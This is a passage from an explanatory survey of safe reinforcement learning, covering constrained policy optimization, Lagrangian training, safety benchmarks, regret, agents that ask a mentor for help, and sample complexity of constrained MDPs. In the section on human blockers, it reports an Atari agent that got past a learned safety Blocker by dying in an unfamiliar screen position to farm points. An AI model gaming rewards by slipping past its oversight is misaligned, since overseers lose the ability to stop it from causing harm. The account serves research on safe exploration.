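The agent runs its current policy, records the rewards and costs, and uses them to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies. It considers only policies within a "trust region", whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by no more than a set amount δ on average. Among those with an estimated cost of at most d, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

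The estimates treat the new policy as if it would visit the same states as the old one, which is nearly true for a small change. Achiam and colleagues prove that this error can raise the new policy's cost to at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action there.

This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140, so a limit of 25 gives a bound of 165. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the second term tenfold requires a δ a hundred times smaller, which slows learning. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit in theory, provided the first policy complies, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

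The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the averages exactly, but in practice it estimates them from samples. Suppose a policy's true average cost is 30 per episode, the limit is 25, and the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 30. About 18% of the time, the average over 30 episodes will be 25 or less, and CPO will treat the policy as compliant.

Achiam and colleagues added two precautions. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, the agent ignores reward and reduces cost. They also gave the agent a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

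In simulated tests of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit, while Lagrangian training often overshot or undershot it. Fixed penalties did worse. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to massive costs, and a penalty of 5 produced a policy that never earned any reward.

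Later methods build on the same idea. *CSPO* (2026) describes one of them, C-TRPO, which includes the cost limit in its measure of distance between policies. This makes its updates more cautious as the policy approaches the limit.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder tasks in Safety Gym in 2019. Three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, each at two levels of danger, for a total of 18 test environments. The robots had to avoid danger zones, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons, and the layout changed in every episode. A robot could be unsafe for up to 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, or 2.5% of the time.

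They measured the final policy's reward and cost, and the cost rate over all of training. The cost rate counts all costs, not only those above the limit, because they reasoned that equal totals usually mean equal risk. They acknowledge that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

The table shows averages over all 18 environments, as a share of the result for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs. TRPO is a similar algorithm that also uses a trust region.

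| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

This reversed the result from 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors in CPO, which kept it from fully meeting the limit in almost every environment. They also tested CPO without the learned prediction of danger that had given it a safety margin, so the test was not entirely fair. The Lagrangian methods lost most of their reward by complying with the limit. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward on average.

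The most widely used successor is Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, which also has tasks where the violation is going too fast (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a much faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million simulated steps, again with a cost limit of 25. The table shows how often each method's final policy had an average cost below the limit, and in how many of the 24 settings the method earned the highest reward among those that complied.

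| Method | Below the limit | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |

PID-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty according to the current excess over the limit, its rate of change, and the sum of past excesses. P3O raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit, and FOCOPS uses a trust region. The plain Lagrangian method still most reliably produces a compliant policy, but usually not the one with the highest reward. Learning from camera images was much harder, and in five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful, even when it ignored cost.

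Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far each method overshot the cost limit on average during training on the easiest level. On a task where a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit during training on this task, although all four met it at the end. PID-Lagrangian overshot less than the plain Lagrangian method on every task where either overshot.

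They also found that three training runs per method, the number Ray and colleagues used, left a margin of error of about 40% of the average score. Small differences in the older results therefore mean little, though the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Starting strict or starting loose

Some violations early in training are avoidable. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) proposes Simmer, which starts with a tight cost limit and gradually relaxes it to the real one. If the warehouse robot started with a limit of 1 scrape instead of 3, its penalty after the first shift would be 0.7 instead of 0.5, and it would slow down on the second shift instead of the third. Even slow driving can't meet a limit of 1, so the schedule would soon have to relax it.

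Simmer also gives the agent its remaining allowance as an input. Sootla and colleagues describe two routes through a danger zone that cross in the middle. Each route stays within the limit, but switching routes at the crossing exceeds it, so a robot's choice there has to depend on how much danger it has already been through. In a simulated pendulum task, adding this information alone almost eliminated violations of the average limit, which made the schedule unnecessary.

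On six Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Simmer earned similar rewards to PID-Lagrangian and generally had a lower cost rate, but it needed more data because it had to learn a series of policies. They say an initial burst of violations is inevitable for a method like theirs, which starts without knowledge of the system. A tighter starting limit makes the burst smaller but doesn't prevent it.

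Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use the opposite schedule, in which a temporary limit starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly to the real limit. They explain that an ordinary multiplier reacts late because it adds up past excesses, and that this delay causes the swings. Their method, ADRC, estimates the disturbances that push the cost up or down and corrects for them. In a simulated racing-car task, PPO exceeded the limit for 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with the PID version and 47% with ADRC. In a separate test on the same task, removing the schedule raised ADRC's figure from 33% to 65%.

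Opposite schedules both help, perhaps because they solve different problems. A strict start makes the penalty rise sooner, while gradual tightening keeps it from overshooting when the cost is already high. The results come from different experiments, so they don't show which schedule is better.

### Safe on average

With a limit of 1, two episodes with costs of 0 and 2 average 1, so the average shows no violation. The same happens with the warehouse robot. Once it settles into its routine, it makes 8 scrapes on every sixth shift and 2 on each of the other five. That is 18 scrapes every six shifts, or exactly 3 per shift, so the robot meets the limit on average even though it will keep going far over it on every sixth shift indefinitely.

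Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, two ways to add up its violations are

weak regret: Σ (J_c(πₖ) − d)
strong regret: Σ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d)

Across 600 shifts of its routine, the warehouse robot has a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 500 scrapes. Most earlier theorems for algorithms of this type bounded only the weak regret. Müller and colleagues object that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall in the previous one.

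Their algorithm damps the swings by pulling the penalty slightly towards zero at every update. It also rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, so that the policy shifts gradually instead of jumping between extremes. In a small, randomly generated simulated problem, the ordinary algorithm never stopped breaking the limit, while theirs settled on a safe policy.

They prove that the strong regret after K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on that average takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a much better rate of about √K, but for an algorithm that takes more computation. Both bounds keep growing with K, so neither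 puts a fixed limit on the total damage. A company can set a limit itself by stopping the run when the damage reaches it, but it may then have no compliant policy.

Even strong regret does not count some violations, because it uses each policy's expected cost. A policy whose cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability has an expected cost of 1 and no regret of either kind. In a simulated driving task, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 79% of test episodes but exceeded four times the limit in 13%, a pattern that an average cost would not show.

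### From simulated violations to real ones

All the experiments described here ran in simulators, so their violations harmed nothing. Lagrangian training makes sense for a company with an accurate simulator, because the final policy usually meets the limit. But that doesn't show that violations on the real system are acceptable.

These results are discouraging as a forecast of learning on real machines. The simpler Safety Gym robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a robot that took exactly the permitted 25 unsafe steps in every episode would have taken 250,000 in total. The humanoid in *CRAX* trained for the equivalent of about 87 days of continuous movement. When it fell, the episode ended and the next began with an undamaged robot. If a real robot fell, someone would have to pick it up and repair it, and a bent leg might change how it walked. The benchmarks count violations but not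 these effects.

Defenders of this approach can reply that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Müller and colleagues argue that without further assumptions, no agent can explore an unknown system without violations, because it can only learn that an action is unsafe by trying it. Methods designed to guarantee safety throughout learning depend on such assumptions, and SafeOpt often tested unsafe options when its assumptions were wrong. A designer who openly plans for 500 scrapes may be better prepared than one who relies on a doubtful Lipschitz constant. An agent that is allowed some violations can also cross the unsafe regions that stop SafeOpt.

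This reply is convincing for scrapes, which each do a little damage that adds up, but it fails when a single mistake can be fatal or end the learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that algorithms such as CPO ensure safety only once they have converged, whereas any action on a poorly understood system could cause catastrophic failure.

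The rotten bridge example shows how bad this can be. Suppose a company trains its delivery robots by the Lagrangian method, with a limit of 0.05 falls per trip, a learning rate of 1 and an update every 30 trips. As in the CC-POMCP example, the robots prefer the bridge until λ passes 2. Each round of 30 trips on the bridge raises λ by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so λ takes five rounds to pass 2, and about 75 robots are destroyed. On the road, λ slowly falls again. Once it drops below 2, the robots return to the bridge and the company loses about 15 more. Assigning a higher cost to each fall would make the penalty rise faster, but it would still start rising only after the first robots had fallen.

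## The case that safe learning needs outside help

The company that trained its delivery robots on the rotten bridge lost about 75 of them, but it could build more. An agent that cannot be replaced or restarted learns nothing useful from a fatal mistake. Yet Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour. They argue that cleverer exploration would not solve this problem, because the agent lacks information that it cannot safely gather alone.

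### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call their basic example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

Suppose that Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent runs for T steps. The agent can't learn anything before it chooses or change the outcome afterwards, so an algorithm controls only the probability p of taking the first of the two actions. The expected total reward is pT if that action leads to Heaven and (1 − p)T if it leads to Hell. These add up to T, so the smaller is at most T/2. Choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected total of T/2, half the best possible, and no algorithm can guarantee more.

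Theorists usually measure learning by regret, the expected reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent has, in this sense, learned its task. In the Heaven or Hell problem, every algorithm has a regret of at least T/2 in one of the two possible worlds, so its average loss there never falls below 0.5. Kosoy (2019) gives nearly the same example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and calls a state like Hell a trap.

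The robot at the fork is in a better position because it can always take the road. An agent with a known harmless action like this can guarantee safety without help, but it can't guarantee both safety and high reward.

### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make the problem solvable into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or it can get external help.

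Errors are recoverable if the agent can get from any state to any other, or if someone periodically resets it. An agent that lands in Hell can then go back and take the other action, having lost only a few steps. Training methods that tolerate violations rely on an assumption of this kind. Some definitions of success make it implicitly, by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current position. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, since no action could improve its situation. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well by such standards in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

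Prior knowledge helps if it identifies a safe action, as in SafeOpt. Other methods start with a complete list of catastrophic actions, or with a fully safe policy and regular resets.

External help means that the agent can ask someone who knows the way to Heaven.

A simulator combines recoverable errors with prior knowledge. The agent tries the first action in the simulator, lands in a simulated Hell, resets the program and tries the second. It then begins its real task knowing which action to take. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the information still comes from outside the agent. Whoever built the simulator had to include enough facts about the real world for the correct action to lead to the simulated Heaven.

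A simulator can reveal a danger that its builder didn't know about. For example, a program that models wood under load can show that a bridge will collapse even if no engineer has worked that out, provided that someone has measured the condition of the wood. Kosoy is concerned with tasks for which simulation is not reliable enough, such as controlling a spaceship, surgery or rescue work, where it may miss some details of the physical world.

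Kosoy does not think it unreasonable to assume prior knowledge, since people already have it for any task they can perform themselves. The difficulty is getting this knowledge into the algorithm. A person can either write it down as a mathematical specification or take part in the learning. Kosoy finds the second option especially attractive because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

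### Why curiosity can be fatal

The Heaven or Hell problem involves a single choice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about agents that keep exploring for as long as they exist.

One theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. "Optimal" here means only doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap can still qualify. The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment yields close to the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

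If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could be unable to do so only if it had lost much of its ability to act.

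The proof shows that the agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it has walked onto a frozen lake 50 times and gained nothing. One computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st walk. The agent's experience doesn't rule out this environment, and the agent must eventually act optimally there too, so it has to walk onto the ice again. The same argument applies after any number of walks. If each walk carries a 1% risk of drowning, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 walks and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

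Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he never tested the idea, whereas an agent covered by the theorem would have to.

One objection is that real agents know more than the theorem assumes. The theorem applies to an agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, including one in which the laws of nature change after the 51st walk. If a designer tells the agent that ice doesn't work that way, the agent no longer has a reason to take the walk, and the proof no longer applies.

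This objection seems right, but it avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving the agent prior knowledge, and the agent's safety then depends on how accurate that knowledge is. Cohen and colleagues themselves discuss agents that weigh each risk by its probability and can decide to stop exploring. In their example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the button will ever give a reward at less than 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455 per step, so the agent stops trying.

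Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. But if the button starts to give reward at step 150, the agent will never find out. Its initial beliefs determine how much it explores, and badly chosen beliefs could also lead it into danger.

### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor choose the next actions, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot. The rest of the time, it does what it currently believes is best. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

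They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Across 20 simulations, Mentee's average reward was higher than the mentor's and higher than those of three agents that explored for themselves, all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Despite the proof, Mentee can still enter a trap by taking an action it wrongly estimates to be best.

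Kosoy's method has a stricter rule for acting alone. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis that is still plausible, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action in each state. An advisor who chooses the best action one time in a hundred is good enough, and the agent can end up doing much better than its advisor.

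Kosoy proves that if the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegated decisions like H^(1/4). Apart from constant factors, lengthening the horizon from 10,000 to 100 million steps raises the number of delegated decisions only tenfold. But the proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the finite-state requirement may not suit a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice. The regret bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses.

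### When to ask

Plaut and colleagues' result also covers infinitely many states. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, gets no resets, and never observes its rewards. At each step it may ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent with access to a mentor must, in general, either keep asking for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can do better only if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

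The agent also has to be able to transfer what it learns between similar states, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. In other words, copying the mentor's action from a nearby state can add only a little risk.

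Their example is a spot on an X-ray. A 3.1 mm spot probably carries about the same cancer risk as a similar 3 mm one. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor treated the smaller one adds at most 0.002 to the risk. But if the danger jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records size as a single number. For the assumption to hold, the description would have to place spots just above 3 mm far from those just below it.

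To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent uses a learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do in the current state. It then finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is closer than a threshold, the agent acts on the prediction. Otherwise, it asks, copies the mentor and adds the answer to its records. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

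At a fork with a new bridge, for example, the robot would cross without asking only if an engineer had sent it over a very similar bridge before. The robot's description of a bridge must include whatever the engineer looks at. If its sensors can't distinguish rotten bridges from sound ones, it can't use the engineer's earlier answers to judge the next bridge.

The method works because it limits how much harm a wrong prediction can do. The agent acts on a prediction only in familiar states, where a mistake adds at most L times the threshold to the risk. Suppose a single number describes each state. For 10,000 steps, the algorithm uses a threshold of 0.01 and makes about 10 mistakes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, so the total added risk is at most about 0.1L. For 100 million steps, it uses a threshold of 0.0001 and makes about 100 mistakes, but each adds so much less risk that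 the total is at most about 0.01L.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with this property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If n numbers describe each state, both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

This always grows more slowly than T, so the average loss and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink towards zero. Regret is the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor when both start from the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is therefore almost T, even if the agent then does as well as possible in Hell. But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless driver may drive recklessly too.

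### What the guarantee costs

The exponent quickly approaches 1 as n increases. The table shows how long a run must be before the formula gives a question on 10% of steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Questions grow like | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10 thousand |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 1 trillion |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |

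With five numbers and ten decisions per second, the run would take more than 3,000 years, and many practical problems need more than five numbers to describe them. Progress is slow mainly because the agent has to ask about every region of the space it visits, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it doesn't have to ask about the whole space.

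Unlike SafeOpt, the agent doesn't need to know L. But the bound on its risk is proportional to L, so an engineer who doesn't know L can't tell how dangerous a run of a given length will be.

The agent must also measure the distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They say that such detection remains a major open problem and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

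An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how hard it can be for an agent to detect unfamiliar situations. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help, which handed control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules worked best, though with only moderate success. Under one, the agent asked when it had no strongly preferred action. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which made a request more likely on levels that took a long time. Plaut points out that the second rule worked only because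 running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun; if the agent were running toward a ravine, it might ask too late.

### A person who can block every action

A person can also watch the agent all the time, so that it doesn't have to recognise danger itself. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games. They slowed the games down, and a person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

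The person's decisions were then used to train a neural network, the Blocker, which supervised the agent for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker was a kind of shield, but it learned from examples and did not need a model of the game. It kept checking every action even after the agent had learned to play well.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined some. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the character must not die on the first level. They chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, without any skill at the game. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

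With supervision, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including those by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering it.

Penalties alone did not work as well. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes, but were not blocked from causing them, never stopped entirely. In Pong, the agent seems to have gradually forgotten how bad the forbidden zone was, so it had to return occasionally to relearn this. When Saunders and colleagues switched off both learning and random choice, its attempts to enter the zone stopped.

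Road Runner was harder. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than going on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right-hand corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to intervene because that position looked so different from its training examples.

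Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without any supervision. At this lower rate, the character would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

They estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

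In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, for a total of about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided the forbidden zone would attempt to enter it only about once every 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. A safer agent can therefore take longer to supervise, because it produces examples of danger less often. For Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent may need 100 million frames to find every room with a dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated at least a year. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

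### Laboratory training or a mentor

Plaut gives two reasons why finishing training in a laboratory or simulator is not enough for agents that work in very varied surroundings, even though human help is expensive. Nobody can cover every situation in training, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet a situation that did not exist when it trained.

Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in the way. The robot cannot tell from its experience whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The designers could add vases to the training, but there would always be some other object they had not thought of. Plaut also rejects constant supervision, because people are too slow and there will be too many agents for them to watch. An AI supervisor could also fail in unfamiliar situations. The remaining option is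 agents that ask for help when they are uncertain and do something harmless while they wait.

Saunders and colleagues object more narrowly that for many tasks it is infeasible to simulate people accurately, especially how they change their strategy in response to an AI system, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

Defenders of simulation can reply that a mentor can't help when decisions have to be made faster than a person can judge them. The tokamak controller would have made 8,000 adjustments in the 0.8 seconds that a person needed to judge one observation in Pong. Saunders and colleagues accept that their method can't handle tasks that are inherently fast. A tokamak is also a much narrower environment than a kitchen, so it is easier to cover in training.

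They can also point out that asking for help works in unforeseen situations only if the agent notices that it is in one. The CoinRun agent often didn't, and neither did the Blocker in Road Runner. More varied practice in a simulator might have prepared both better. A simulator could also reduce the mentor's work. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, so that its human supervisor would see examples of danger sooner.

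This reply is strong for fast, well-understood machines but weaker for the coffee robot. A simulator can show that the vase will break, but not whether its owner would mind. Someone has to supply that information, either as a penalty in the simulator or by answering when the robot asks.

The two approaches can work together, as they do in raising children. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the end of those years, the child should be able to judge which unknown dangers to avoid. A delivery robot could likewise practise on simulated bridges, then call an engineer when it reaches one unlike any it has crossed.

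## Does learning without a simulator need more data?

A delivery robot with a simulator can test any bridge immediately, while a robot on real roads has to travel to each one. Even so, theorists have proved that both need roughly the same number of trials to learn the same task when the problem is small enough to list every state. These proofs cover the number of trials and the quality of the final policy, but they provide little information about how much harm the trials do.

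### Two standards for the final policy

The sample complexity of a task is the number of samples an algorithm needs to return a good enough policy with high probability. In a CMDP, "good enough" has two common meanings. Both require an expected reward within ε of the best policy that respects the cost limit d. Relaxed feasibility allows the final policy's expected cost to reach d + ε, while strict feasibility allows no more than d. With ε = 0.01, the final policy for the robot at the fork could carry up to a 6% risk of falling under the relaxed standard, but only 5% under the strict one.

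The strict standard is hardest to meet when even the safest policy is close to the limit. The Slater constant, ζ, measures the slack, which is the limit minus the safest policy's expected cost. The robot's safest policy is to take the road, which has no cost, so its slack is the full limit of 0.05. The warehouse robot makes at least 2 scrapes per shift against a limit of 3, so its slack is 1.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many simulator samples each standard requires. Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, builds a model from the results and finds a policy in that model by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, it needs

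relaxed: S · A · H³ / ε²
strict: S · A · H⁵ / (ε² · ζ²)

samples, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. H is the length of the task, which in their discounted setting means 1/(1 − γ). Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1.

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no cost limit, so the limit adds almost nothing to the data required if a small final violation is acceptable. The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 100/0.25 = 400 for a task of 10 steps with a slack of 0.5. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.5, the relaxed formula gives 1.6 million samples and the strict one 640 million.

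### Where the factor of 400 comes from

An algorithm has only estimates of the costs, so a policy that seems to meet the limit d exactly may exceed it. To ensure that the policy complies, the algorithm must use a tighter limit, d − Δ, where the margin Δ covers the estimation error.

This margin reduces the reward. One way to meet the tighter limit is to follow the best policy in most episodes and the safest policy in a random share Δ/ζ of them. The safest policy costs ζ less than the limit, so the mixture costs at most d − Δ. In the worst case, the best policy earns H and the safest earns nothing, and the mixture loses H · Δ/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the margin can be at most

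Δ = ε · ζ / H

With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, Δ is ε/20, so the algorithm must estimate the cost 20 times as accurately as under the relaxed standard. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes 400 times as much data.

The loss is often smaller than this worst case. Suppose the robot knows that the bridge is rotten and crosses it on a random 10% of its trips. A margin of 0.01 cuts that share to 8% and lowers the robot's average reward only from 4.1 to 4.08, because the road gives nearly as much reward as the bridge. If the road gave no reward, the same margin would lower the average by a fifth.

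But no algorithm can avoid the factor in every problem. Vaswani and colleagues prove this with a family of problems that differ only in the chance of staying in one state after one action. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look unsafe, and an algorithm that rejects that policy loses far more reward than the size of the error. They also show that their algorithm doesn't need to know the slack ζ beforehand, because it can use extra samples to estimate it to within a factor of two.

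Two papers from 2025 extend these results. Liu and colleagues, who study linear CMDPs with a simulator, obtain the same two formulas when they apply their general method to problems with a finite number of states. Their proof covers only high accuracies, where ε is at most 1/H² (0.01 for a 10-step task).

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. The amount of data needed depends on how long the system takes to settle down and how much the starting state affects later totals, instead of on the length of the task. The strict standard needs 1/ζ² times as much data as the relaxed one, where ζ is the slack per step. A slack of 0.5 over ten steps is 0.05 per step, which again gives a factor of 400.

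Their final policy draws one fixed policy at random at the start and follows it forever. This is odd for a safety method because the limit applies to the average over this draw, so an unlucky draw can leave the agent above the limit permanently.

### The same order of data without a simulator

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask what happens if the agent has no simulator and must start each episode from the same initial state. They prove these bounds:

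| Access | Unit | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | single steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| No simulator | episodes of H steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The two results use different units because they address different problems. In the simulator result, an action has the same outcome probabilities at every step. In the online result, these probabilities may change from one step of an episode to the next, so the agent has H times as many to learn. Each episode also provides H observations, so the two factors of H cancel.

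Any lower bound on the data needed with a simulator also applies to an online agent, because anyone with a simulator could run the online algorithm inside it. Liu, Li and Yang use this argument to show that their strict bound is close to the best possible. For problems of this kind, being able to query any state therefore reduces the data needed by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

This is consistent with Deep Sea, where many agents failed without resets because their exploration methods were poor. A 50-row version has only 1,275 states, and an agent that explores systematically can visit all of them from the normal start. Since the bounds grow with the number of states, we can conclude little from their match about a robot with a camera. Resets could still greatly reduce the data such a robot needs, as Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture.

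The online algorithm is also far from practical. Liu, Li and Yang report no experiments. Before each episode, their method repeatedly alternates between choosing a policy and adjusting the multiplier. In the example with 640 million episodes, the formula for the number of these rounds gives about 64 million per episode, ignoring constants.

### What the agent may do in the meantime

"Strict" describes only the policy that the algorithm returns. The online algorithm's initial estimates give every policy the maximum reward and zero cost. As it collects data, it subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, so an unfamiliar action looks safer than the data suggest. This helps the algorithm explore, but it is dangerous when an unfamiliar action could cause real harm.

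In their review of earlier work, Liu, Li and Yang write that they build on the assumption that a safe policy and its true cost are known. But their algorithm's inputs include the slack ζ and no safe policy, so nothing keeps its first episodes within the limit.

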